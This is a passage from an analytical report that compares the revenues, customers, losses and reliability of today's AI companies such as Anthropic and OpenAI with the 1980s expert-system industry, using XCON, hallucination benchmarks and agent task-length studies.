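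Chip sales also complicate the total. Nvidia had revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026), several times what Anthropic and OpenAI sold. Its customers use the chips for years, so much of that revenue is investment in future AI services rather than payment for present ones. The safest way to size the market is to count only what final users pay, just as GDP includes bread but not the flour used to make it. That also means excluding what a software company pays Anthropic for the Claude model in its product.

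Double counting is an arithmetic error that readers can correct if they know who pays whom. Circular revenue is more worrying because the seller supplies the money its customer spends. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, including $15 billion from hyperscalers, of which $5 billion came from Amazon. Amazon also rents computers to Anthropic. If Anthropic spent that $5 billion renting Amazon's computers, Amazon would gain $5 billion in sales without any outside customer paying for anything.

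A rough check is whether the buyer's own customers could have paid for its purchases. Anthropic's could have, since by Sacra's figures its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that the timing of receipts and payments helped in the first half. OpenAI's customers paid for less than half of its third-quarter costs. Стаценко (2026), in *Выручка OpenAI в III квартале достигла $10 млрд* ("OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter reached $10 billion"), puts its adjusted operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, which implies costs of about $21 billion. So a cloud company's sales to OpenAI depend largely on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money, even when the cloud company is not the investor.

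### One comparison in full

The most direct comparison is between vendor sales in 1993 and Anthropic's booked revenue. Both cover software and services sold by North American companies to customers anywhere, including the estimated 20 to 30 percent of 1993 vendor sales that were exports. Neither includes in-house systems or separate hardware sales.

1. Start with vendor sales of about $200 million in 1993.
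2. Adjust for inflation. American consumer prices have risen about 2.3-fold since then, which makes $460 million in today's money.
3. Divide Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, $16.286 billion, by $460 million. The answer is about 35.

One company therefore sold about 35 times as much in six months as all North American AI vendors sold in a year. It took in roughly $90 million a day, so it matched their annual total in about five days.

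Anthropic's revenue remains several times larger than the earlier market under different assumptions. If prices had tripled instead, the ratio would still be 27. If a third of Anthropic's revenue belonged to middlemen, it would be about 24. Comparing Anthropic's half-year revenue with the whole world market of 1993, including in-house systems, gives a ratio of about 8. Even the doubtful figure of $1 billion for 1985 is only about $3 billion in today's money, less than a fifth of Anthropic's sales in those six months.

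### Paper losses and operating losses

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue, but most of that loss had little to do with selling AI.

| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | 72.4 | 21.9 | 94.3 |
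| Other items, net | 7.7 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may swap the loan for shares worth $100. The company then doubles in value, so the shares are worth $200. If the company carries the note at its current value, it now shows a debt of $200 and has to report a loss of $100, although no cash has left the business. The loss grows as the company's value rises, and if the value fell while the notes were outstanding, the company would report a gain. The loss reflects the fact that existing owners end up with a smaller share of the company when the lender converts. It doesn't represent money spent on running Claude.

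The remaining items are also mostly non-cash. Franzen found $8.72 billion of other non-cash charges on financial instruments in the first half, though gains elsewhere partly offset them.

The operating loss leaves these charges out and is the better guide to the business. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It attributes the change mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, at high prices, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's preferred measure, which also leaves out share-based pay, gives a profit margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent. Leaving out share-based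 pay is more generous than leaving out the notes, because employees would presumably want cash if they didn't get shares. *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026) notes that the second quarter was the only one of the last seven with an operating profit.

With the paper charges set aside, the sellers of both periods can go in one table.

| Sellers | Period | Revenue | Loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
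|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four public AI vendors | 1988–93 | $473 million | $106 million | 22 cents |
| Vendors in the Commerce survey | 1989–92 | $224 million | $11 million | 5 cents |
| Anthropic (operating) | Jan–Sept 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | 4 cents |
| OpenAI (adjusted operating) | July–Sept 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | $1.09 |

The measures of loss differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But OpenAI is losing about five times as much per dollar of sales as the four public vendors did, which is a large enough difference to matter. Much of that loss is presumably spending on future models, which OpenAI could cut if it had to. The vendors had less to cut because so much of their cost was the work their customers were paying for.

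### What size protects against

The size of today's sales does protect AI research, and a government's loss of interest in AI could no longer start an AI winter by itself. In the early 1990s the vendors' total sales were only about equal to American spending on AI research, and the federal government provided three-quarters of that spending. The vendors could not have replaced the federal money even if they had been profitable, and the companies in the Commerce survey agreed that business would not pay for the research the field needed. Today a company like Anthropic can pay for a great deal of research out of its own sales. Alphabet, which made a profit of $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion according to Fortune, can also pay for AI out of its other businesses.

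Sellers are less protected, because their costs have grown along with their sales. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its operating expenses by $6.9 billion. Share prices are even less protected, since they depend on how fast investors expect sales to grow. OpenAI's sales were flat in the autumn at the highest level in its history, and a market bust could begin the same way, while customers are spending as much as ever.

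Being larger than the entire AI industry of 1993 does not help a company in trouble. If Anthropic lost 90 percent of its sales, its annual sales would still be nearly eight times those of all the 1993 vendors combined, but they would pay for only about a twentieth of the computing it has agreed to buy over the next twelve months.

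## Who the customers are and how easily they can leave

Anthropic's risk of losing most of its sales depends on how many customers it has, how much of its revenue comes from the largest few, and how firmly their contracts bind them. A streaming service has millions of subscribers, so no single one matters, but any of them can cancel this month. A shipyard may have only one customer, a navy with a ten-year contract. The expert-system vendors of the 1980s had few customers, who had no obligation to buy again.

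### A million dollars a month

The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a meeting where founders of expert-system companies tried to explain, about thirty years later, why their industry had declined. Brad Allen of Inference Corporation, which sold a shell called ART, recalled that the month after it first shipped, the company was taking in a million dollars a month. He called this "an illusion because it was all early adopters". The federal government was spending so heavily on AI that the first vendors got a distorted picture of demand. Their customers were organisations finding out what expert systems could do. Allen said that once these customers knew, they decided the software was too expensive or that they would do the work themselves.

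Sales of twelve or thirteen packages a month at $80,000, the top price INPUT quoted in 1985, were enough to produce a million dollars. Only a few people in each organisation might use such a package, and INPUT thought companies would find the expense, including a workstation for each user, hard to justify except in critical circumstances. It expected much of the next year's demand to come from aerospace and defence firms, with banks, insurers and manufacturers also paying for systems.

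A shell was also largely a one-time purchase. To keep sales at a million dollars a month, a vendor had to find another dozen such buyers every month. Sales would fall once all the organisations with money for experiments had bought a copy, even if they were all happy with it.

Allen's account explains how AI could spread widely among large companies while the companies selling it struggled. But he gave no figure for how much of Inference's revenue came from government money, and others at the meeting blamed poor chief executives or software that was too hard to use.

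### Why wide use did not keep the vendors alive

By one 1994 estimate, 70 to 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies used AI "to varying degrees". That phrase could cover anything from a single prototype to a system a company relied on every day. The estimate also includes systems that companies had built themselves, which earned vendors little or nothing.

By 1993, in-house work on expert systems was worth more than vendors' sales of them, according to Commerce Department figures. In 1985, however, INPUT had told vendors that Fortune 500 companies lacked the expertise to develop these systems in-house.

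Software Memories' *AI memories*, a blog post by an analyst who worked with AI vendors in the 1980s, gives one example. At a small conference in 1984, a speaker from United Airlines said the airline had built its own system for pricing flights and was gaining more than $100 million a year from it. The analyst assumed the speaker had misspoken, though others in the audience believed him. If the speaker was right, one airline was gaining almost as much from one system as INPUT expected all customers to spend on AI software and services in 1985, and no vendor was getting a share.

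Customers could build their own systems because they already had the most valuable part, the knowledge. A vendor's knowledge engineer had to interview the airline's staff to learn about ticket prices, and the airline's own programmers could do the same. Ed Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who helped start Teknowledge and Intellicorp, said, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Reid Smith, who had watched from inside the oil-services company Schlumberger, suggested at the founders' meeting that the vendors' tools had done little to help gather knowledge.

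Some customers wanted a finished system instead of building their own. Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems said that chief executives expected to recover their money within a year, and sometimes within six months. A $500,000 prototype had to save $500,000 in its first year. But the buyer of a shell had to pay for the software, the workstation and months of interviews before saving anything.

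McCune's own experience was better because he sold finished systems to the military. He said he built a signal-analysis system for $1 million, and that five years later a senior official thanked him for saving $500 million and ordered more. He could say little about what the system did, so the saving is hard to check. Inference survived by moving into customer-service software, where it sold an application.

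Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter about the industry, thought there had simply never been enough demand for large expert systems. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, disagreed. He said customers bought ART and then turned off its advanced features because they didn't understand them, and that the remaining features weren't enough for the system to pay for itself.

Harmon's own evidence suggests that there was demand for narrower software. Banks and government agencies later bought "business rules" software, often from former expert-system vendors, to apply procedures that were already in their manuals. Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules. These customers did not have to interview experts, so the software did most of what they needed. Demand failed to appear for tools that left customers to do the hardest part themselves.

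A language model is closer to what those customers wanted. It comes with a great deal of general knowledge, and a buyer can try it the same day without a special workstation or a knowledge engineer.

### A billion users, and what they bring in

AI assistants now have far more users than any expert system had. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users the same month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly counts. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in total for the company.

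Most of these people probably pay nothing. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, including sales to businesses, was less than $3 a month per weekly user. If all that revenue had come from $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have had about 170 million subscribers, or one user in seven. This estimate is rough, because cheaper plans would raise the number and sales to businesses would lower it.

Free users can bring in revenue, since some subscribe later and OpenAI has begun testing advertisements. But a billion users offer little protection against a fall in revenue if most of it comes from a much smaller group.

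According to Rijo, more than 11,900 Anthropic customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million.

| Anthropic's customers, twelve months to September 2026 | Number | Revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 each | 11,900 | $26.1 billion (74%) | $2.2 million |
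| Less than $100,000 each | About 40 million | $9.2 billion (26%) | $230 |

The smaller customers spend on average close to the price of a year of Claude Pro, the basic $20-a-month subscription. But many joined partway through the year, and some are small businesses that spend far more than the average.

Even the number of users at paying companies can be misleading, because one decision by a company could end access for all its users. Deloitte, for example, has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra.

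### Paying by the token

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment and whose contracts let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

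Usage charges depend on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 for every million tokens it reads and $20 for every million it writes. Suppose a software company has an AI agent check its code every night. The agent reads two million tokens and writes 100,000, so the company pays $8 for the reading and $2 for the writing. If the company switches to Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs half as much, its bill for the same number of tokens falls from $10 to $5 a night. If it then runs the check every other night, the average falls to $2.50 a night, and Anthropic has lost three-quarters of its revenue from this job without losing the customer.

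In the 1980s, a vendor's sales dried up when it ran out of new buyers. A company that charges by use keeps earning money from existing customers every month, but its revenue can fall if they use less, even if none of them leave.

So far, Anthropic's customers have mostly been using more. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026. This measure usually compares what a company's customers from a year earlier spend now with what they spent then, counting those who have left as zero. If ten customers each spent $100 last year, and two have left while the other eight now spend $1,125 each, the total has risen from $1,000 to $9,000. Retention is then 900 percent, even though a fifth of the customers have left. The figure is therefore strong evidence that spending has grown, but weak evidence of how many customers stayed.

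It also suggests that much of the growth is coming from existing customers. If the measure compares quarterly spending with the same quarter a year earlier, they would account for about $12.4 billion of the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue. Many of these customers have contracts that let them cut their spending as quickly as they raised it.

Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. Its contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. But sales rose faster. At each quarter's rate, the contracts equaled about 85 days of revenue in June and about 75 in September.

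Some of the money may also arrive years from now. Even if all $13.8 billion arrived within twelve months, it would cover only about a fifth of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes under its purchase commitments and leases over the same period.

Nolan reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new models together reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, assuming customers had used the models just as much at the higher prices.

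### Two large customers or four million small ones

Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to a draft of the prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026) ("Anthropic's prospectus tells all"), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts their shares at 12 percent each, or about $1.1 billion in total. The draft also includes a warning, reported in Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), that many of the largest customers have no long-term contracts and could cut or stop their spending.

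The 2025 share is already out of date. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, and the five largest made up about 25 percent. In the third quarter, the five largest made up 21 percent, which implies about 29 percent in the first half. Revenue is becoming less concentrated, mainly because sales to other customers are growing faster.

Based on the current figures, the two largest customers together supply between 10 and 20 percent of revenue. The upper limit is 20 percent because neither customer is above 10 percent. The lower limit is 10 percent because the two largest of five customers must supply at least two-fifths of what the five supply. The table applies this range to Anthropic's twelve-month revenue of about $35.3 billion and compares the result with other losses. It applies the nine-month shares to the whole year, which should make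 little difference because most of the year's revenue came in those nine months.

| Event | Share of revenue lost | Revenue lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest customers leave | 10–20% | $3.5–7.1 billion |
| One in ten of the smaller customers leaves | 2.6% | $0.9 billion |
| Every business that pays by use cuts its use by a tenth | 7.9% | $2.8 billion |
| Anthropic drops every customer that breaks its rules | 5–7% | $1.8–2.5 billion |

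Losing the two largest customers would cost four to eight times as much as losing four million average small ones. At the third quarter's rate, losing those two would cost at most $3.4 billion a quarter. Quarterly revenue had just risen by $5.4 billion, so the loss would be manageable while sales are growing as they did this summer.

The 10% drop in use is more worrying than it looks because it doesn't require any customer to cancel. A company could cut its use that much just by telling employees to choose a cheaper model for routine work. Having many customers protects a seller only if they have different reasons to cut back, and a recession or a general tightening of technology budgets could lead thousands of them to do so in the same quarter.

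Anthropic would be choosing to lose revenue if it enforced its usage policy and commercial terms. It estimates that customers who violate either brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It might be able to get some of these customers to comply and keep them, so the figure in the table is an upper estimate.

### Where a customer can go

Anthropic has not named its two largest customers of 2025. QbitAI reports that some investors guess they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools. Whether or not they are right, both tools also offer competitors' models, so Anthropic loses revenue if users switch models, even if the tool's maker remains a customer.

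Many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and they move work between them as new models come out. Moving everything takes effort, since a company has to test the new model on its own tasks and adjust the software around it. But because these companies already have accounts with both, they can move one task at a time.

A seller can also drive a customer away by competing with it. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

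These departures hurt Anthropic but don't necessarily shrink the AI market, because the money goes to another AI company. If they became common, they could cause a vendor shakeout, but an AI winter would require customers to stop spending on AI altogether. In the 1980s, many customers who left a vendor brought the work in-house, so their spending left the merchant market.

Taking the work in-house is harder now, because few customers could afford to train a frontier model. But customers can start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is fairly close to what United Airlines did, except that Cursor started with a model Moonshot had paid to train. Customers without the hardware to run open-weight models can rent access to them from American providers such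 as Fireworks.

Cost gives customers a reason to consider leaving. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were becoming alarmed by their AI bills. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far". In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40 percent of respondents put their cost savings from AI below 10 percent. Some of those companies may have bought AI to do more work rather than to save money, so the survey doesn't show that they were disappointed. In the quarter after the Axios report, Anthropic's sales rose by 47 percent, much less than the 144 percent of the quarter before, but still too fast to suggest that customers were leaving in large numbers.

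Allen's early adopters bought expert systems to find out whether they were worth having. Most of Anthropic's revenue probably comes from customers who are past that stage, because a company that is only testing a product rarely raises its spending ninefold. Start-ups are the most likely exception. A start-up that pays for Claude with investors' money depends on that funding much as Allen's customers depended on federal money. If the funding ends, it may have to stop buying Claude, however useful it finds the product. Anthropic counts such a start-up in the same group as a profitable bank with the same bill.

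## Testing whether the product is reliable enough to keep

Customers who can leave at short notice will keep paying only while the product saves them more than its mistakes cost. Senator lists brittleness among the main reasons people came to see expert systems as a failed technology. A system's answers became unreliable near the edge of what its rules covered, and it gave no sign of this. Sceptics think language models have the same defect, though their answers are more fluent. But expert systems also became harder to correct as they grew.

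### How a set of rules breaks

In the toy version of XCON, rule 3 keeps adding a separate power supply even after the company releases an extension cabinet with a built-in one. The program doesn't detect that the situation is new, and its output looks just like correct output.

Somebody in the factory has to notice that the program is adding a separate supply to a new cabinet that already has its own. A specialist then writes a new rule that removes the separate supply in such cases. But once the program removes it, the old rule's conditions hold again and the program puts it back, repeating this loop forever on every order for the new cabinet. To stop the loop, the specialist also has to change the old rule, after checking what else depends on it.

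The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. With n rules there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 281,000 for 750 rules and 19 million for 6,200. The two rules in most pairs are unrelated, and programmers can group rules by task to keep them apart, but someone has to maintain the groups.

Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, give the classic example of brittleness, though they suspect the story is apocryphal. A medical program concludes from laboratory results that a man is pregnant, because it lacks the information that only women become pregnant. A trainee who knew much less about laboratory tests would have asked for help.

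Researchers also tried to make programs signal when they needed human help. Their method recorded the values from earlier cases and raised a warning when a new case fell outside them. In an early trial, they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand. The program warned about every error, but about 40 percent of cases set off a needless warning. In larger tests, which used software in place of the human expert, the warnings caught many errors but missed others.

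### XCON at work

XCON, the system that checked DEC's computer orders, began at Carnegie Mellon under the name R1. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls that the first prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. He guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

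DEC tested this version on its 50 most recent orders, and the six experts who checked the results found 12 mistakes. All were easy to fix, and most were in details that DEC's own staff never worked out. R1 went into regular use in January 1980, and people at DEC expected it to get at least 90 percent of orders right before long. But between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

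The reports overstate R1's failures. Their causes were split fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules therefore led to reports on roughly 16 percent of orders. McDermott attributed this to R1 having so far processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place.

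DEC could use such a program because a person checked its work. The employee who had configured these computers by hand became R1's "supervisor" and passed only correct diagrams to the technicians.

| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added |
| Mid-1980 | 500 | Carnegie Mellon rewrote the program |
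| December 1980 | 850 | New tasks and missing knowledge added |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covered all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changed every year |

About 250 of the 350 rules added to R1 in the second half of 1980 gave it new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room. The other 100 or so were repairs that supplied missing knowledge.

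The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, the staff have to change about 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. Engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over XCON. DEC later gave new maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. When DEC acquired a related system for its sales staff, it had to train other people to maintain that system because the XCON team had no time.

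Accounts differ on how badly the rules interfered with one another. McDermott found that adding knowledge was straightforward once the experts had supplied it, and that adding major abilities required almost no change to existing rules. But he also thought that adding rules piecemeal made the program convoluted, and the 1980 rewrite removed about 150 rules by cutting repetition and simplifying. In a comment on Software Memories, a reader who says he helped bring XCON into DEC gives a harsher account. He remembers new rules sending the program into loops that took hours to trace, and a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order. This is one man's memory of events decades earlier, but it fits DEC's decision to change languages.

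XCON was still worth having. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Haigh repeats a boast of more than $40 million, but that figure also covers a related system, which may explain the difference. A course text from the University of Auckland gives about $40 million and adds that XCON cost DEC many millions. Even the lower figure would have paid for a large maintenance staff. A company with a tenth of DEC's orders would have saved far less, though its products might have changed just as often.

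### Why the experts could not just write it down

Experts often left out knowledge without realising it. McDermott found that DEC's specialists could explain much of what they knew only after seeing R1 make a mistake. For two parts of the job, they swore they had told him everything relevant, so he wrote fixed procedures instead of rules. They had not, and his team later replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

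Compton and Jansen offer an explanation based on maintaining a medical system called GARVAN-ES1. They argue that experts justify why a decision is correct, in a way that depends on the context, but never report how they reached it. For example, a doctor might say that one patient has a certain illness and another does not because the first has a high hormone level. That may be a good way to tell these two patients apart, but as a general rule it would also diagnose the illness in people whose level is high because of a drug they take.

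One remedy for the upkeep problem, called ripple-down rules, was to store each correction as an exception to the rule that had failed, along with the case that prompted it. The software rejected any new rule that would change the answer to a stored case. Pathologists used the method to build a large system for interpreting laboratory reports, without a knowledge engineer and while the system was in use. So the upkeep problem could be at least partly solved, although an expert still had to spot each error.

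At the Computer History Museum meeting, Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu Laboratories in 1987 what message to take back to the United States. The answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Harmon added that the knowledge kept changing, so even an excellent set of rules would be out of date within a year or two.

### What goes wrong in a language model

A language model gets its general knowledge from text. Senator points out that nobody has curated this knowledge and that some of it may be wrong. The knowledge is also spread over a huge number of parameters that people can hardly examine. When XCON made a mistake, DEC's staff could look for the faulty rule. A company that uses a language model can change its instructions, supply better documents, add a check or wait for the next version, but it can't correct a single fact inside the model.

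A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token and, usually, picking at random among the likely ones. A false date can be as probable as the true one, and the sentence around it will read just as smoothly. People call such errors hallucinations. The random choice also means that the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. A rule-based system makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so the mistake is easier to reproduce and fix.

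Unlike the program in the pregnancy story, a language model can decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models decline when they should. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

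| Model | Setting | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum effort | 50% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | High effort | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4% |

These percentages are wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. They are not the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the other 400. That is 236 wrong answers, or 28 percent of all the answers it gives. A second model answers only 500 correctly but gives wrong answers to just 4 percent of the rest. That is 20 wrong answers, or about 4 percent of all the answers it gives. The first model is more useful than the second only to people who can check the answers quickly.

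Some leading models in the table guess on very few of the questions they can't answer, so frequent guessing is avoidable. But a model can rank near the top and still guess more often than not, so better general ability doesn't automatically fix the problem. Recalling facts is also only part of what customers pay for, and an agent that works for hours has many more chances to go wrong.

### Errors over many steps

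If an agent completes each step of a job correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, then the chance of successfully finishing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step jobs. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets it do jobs ten times as long with about the same chance of success. XCON also needed a very low error rate per step. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, so its 12 mistakes in 50 orders amounted to about one mistake in 4,200 steps. At one mistake in 1,000 steps, about 63 percent of the orders would have contained a mistake.

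The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine-tenths of its jobs, but misunderstands something in the remaining tenth and gets only 90 percent of those steps right. It still averages 99 percent per step. But it finishes about 90 percent of its 100-step jobs, not the 37 percent the formula predicts, because its errors are concentrated in a few jobs. The formula can also be too optimistic if the success rate comes from short jobs, since the later steps of a long job may be harder when the agent has more to keep track of.

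Agents can also correct their own errors. If a check catches 90 percent of errors in time for the agent to fix them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from one in 100 steps to one in 1,000, and the chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37 to 90 percent. In programming, a compiler and tests can do some of this checking. A second language model can check work that has no such test, but it may well make the same mistakes as the first.

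### Long tasks and repeated tasks

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task an agent can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success to the time people had needed. They used the curve to estimate the task lengths at which the model succeeds 50 percent and 80 percent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, these were 59 minutes and 15 minutes. These are the times a person would need, and the model may be much faster.

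That model is long out of date, and the best ones now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent lengths still matters to a customer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that assumption, if the 50 percent length is h, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 to the power t/h. The 80 percent length is then about a third of h, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly close to the measured 15.

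By the same formula, an agent that succeeds on half of all eight-hour tasks would succeed on 80 percent of tasks lasting about two and a half hours, and on 99 percent of tasks lasting about seven minutes. These are estimates from a simple model, and the seven-minute figure is the least certain because a few badly worded tasks can distort a measured success rate that high.

Repeating a task measures consistency more directly. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline while following the company's rules and updating its records correctly. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61 percent of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but on only about 25 percent in all eight of eight attempts.

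If the agent had had the same independent 61 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 2 percent of tasks. It did better than that, because it could do some tasks reliably. It reliably failed others, and its results varied on a large group in between. A company that can tell these groups apart can hand over the tasks an agent always gets right and leave the ones it always gets wrong to its staff. The tasks with varying results are the most troublesome, because a successful trial doesn't guarantee that the agent will succeed next week.

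More recent evidence favours the sceptics on this point. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on two sets of tasks. It examined whether agents behaved the same way on repeated runs, coped with small changes, failed predictably and avoided serious harm. Recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study dates from early 2026, so it does not cover this autumn's models.

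### Is there a ceiling?

Sceptics can say that the old pattern is repeating, in which a system does well in a demonstration but fails on rare cases in use, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The number of rules in R1 tripled between the prototype and the first working version, mostly to handle special situations, and the system needed constant maintenance after that.

Expert systems improved one rule at a time, and each rule helped with one task. XCON's thousands of rules could not be used in a hospital, and DEC had to maintain its own sales system separately. A new language model, by contrast, tends to be better at programming, translation and medical questions at once, and its developer can spread the cost of building it over all its customers. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of the tasks models could complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about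 every seven months since 2019, and that the length they could complete with an 80 percent success rate had grown at a similar pace.

This reply is convincing about the knowledge bottleneck, which arose because people had to enter knowledge by hand. It is less convincing about rare cases, since the results on guessing and consistency suggest that reliability can lag well behind ability. But customers don't need a perfect product, as DEC's use of R1 showed. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking the agent's work takes ten minutes, and the person redoes any job the agent gets wrong. Leaving aside the agent's price and any errors the check misses, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than one time in six. If checking takes 50 minutes, it must succeed more than five times in six. Faster checks can therefore make an unreliable agent worth paying for even if the agent doesn't improve.

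A ceiling on reliability would probably appear first at high success rates. If the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time stopped growing for several generations while the 50 percent length kept rising, models would occasionally do more impressive things without becoming much easier to rely on. A lasting gap between success on one attempt and success on eight out of eight would suggest the same problem. On factual questions, a ceiling would be evident if developers could reduce guessing only by making models decline questions they used to answer correctly. One bad result would prove little in any of these cases, because old tests become too easy and new ones may be harder in unintended ways.

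XCON shows why measuring accuracy alone is not enough. In 1987 its performance was satisfactory, but it had become hard to change. The modern equivalent would be the difficulty of fixing a known failure without causing new ones. A customer can measure this by keeping a few hundred of its past jobs, including the ones that went wrong, and running every new model on all of them several times. If each new version fixes some failures but breaks about as many jobs that used to work, the customer will need as many people checking the output as before, however much the model's public scores have risen.

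## Counting the pilots that reach everyday use

A company that tries out a model on its own past jobs is running a pilot, a limited trial before anyone depends on the system. Many pilots lead to nothing. In August 2025, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) reported in Fortune that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and investors were alarmed. Expert systems also had a poor record of lasting in everyday use, so the figure seemed to confirm that the old pattern was back. But the people who quote it rarely agree on what counts as a failure or what total the failures are measured against.

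### One company, four success rates

Suppose a company collects 100 ideas for using AI. It tries 40 of them in pilots, puts 10 into everyday use, and can show a profit from 4.

| Division | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 profitable ÷ 100 ideas | 4% | How many ideas end up making money? |
| 4 profitable ÷ 40 pilots | 10% | How many pilots end up making money? |
| 10 deployed ÷ 40 pilots | 25% | How many pilots reach everyday use? |
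| 4 profitable ÷ 10 deployed | 40% | How many working systems make money? |

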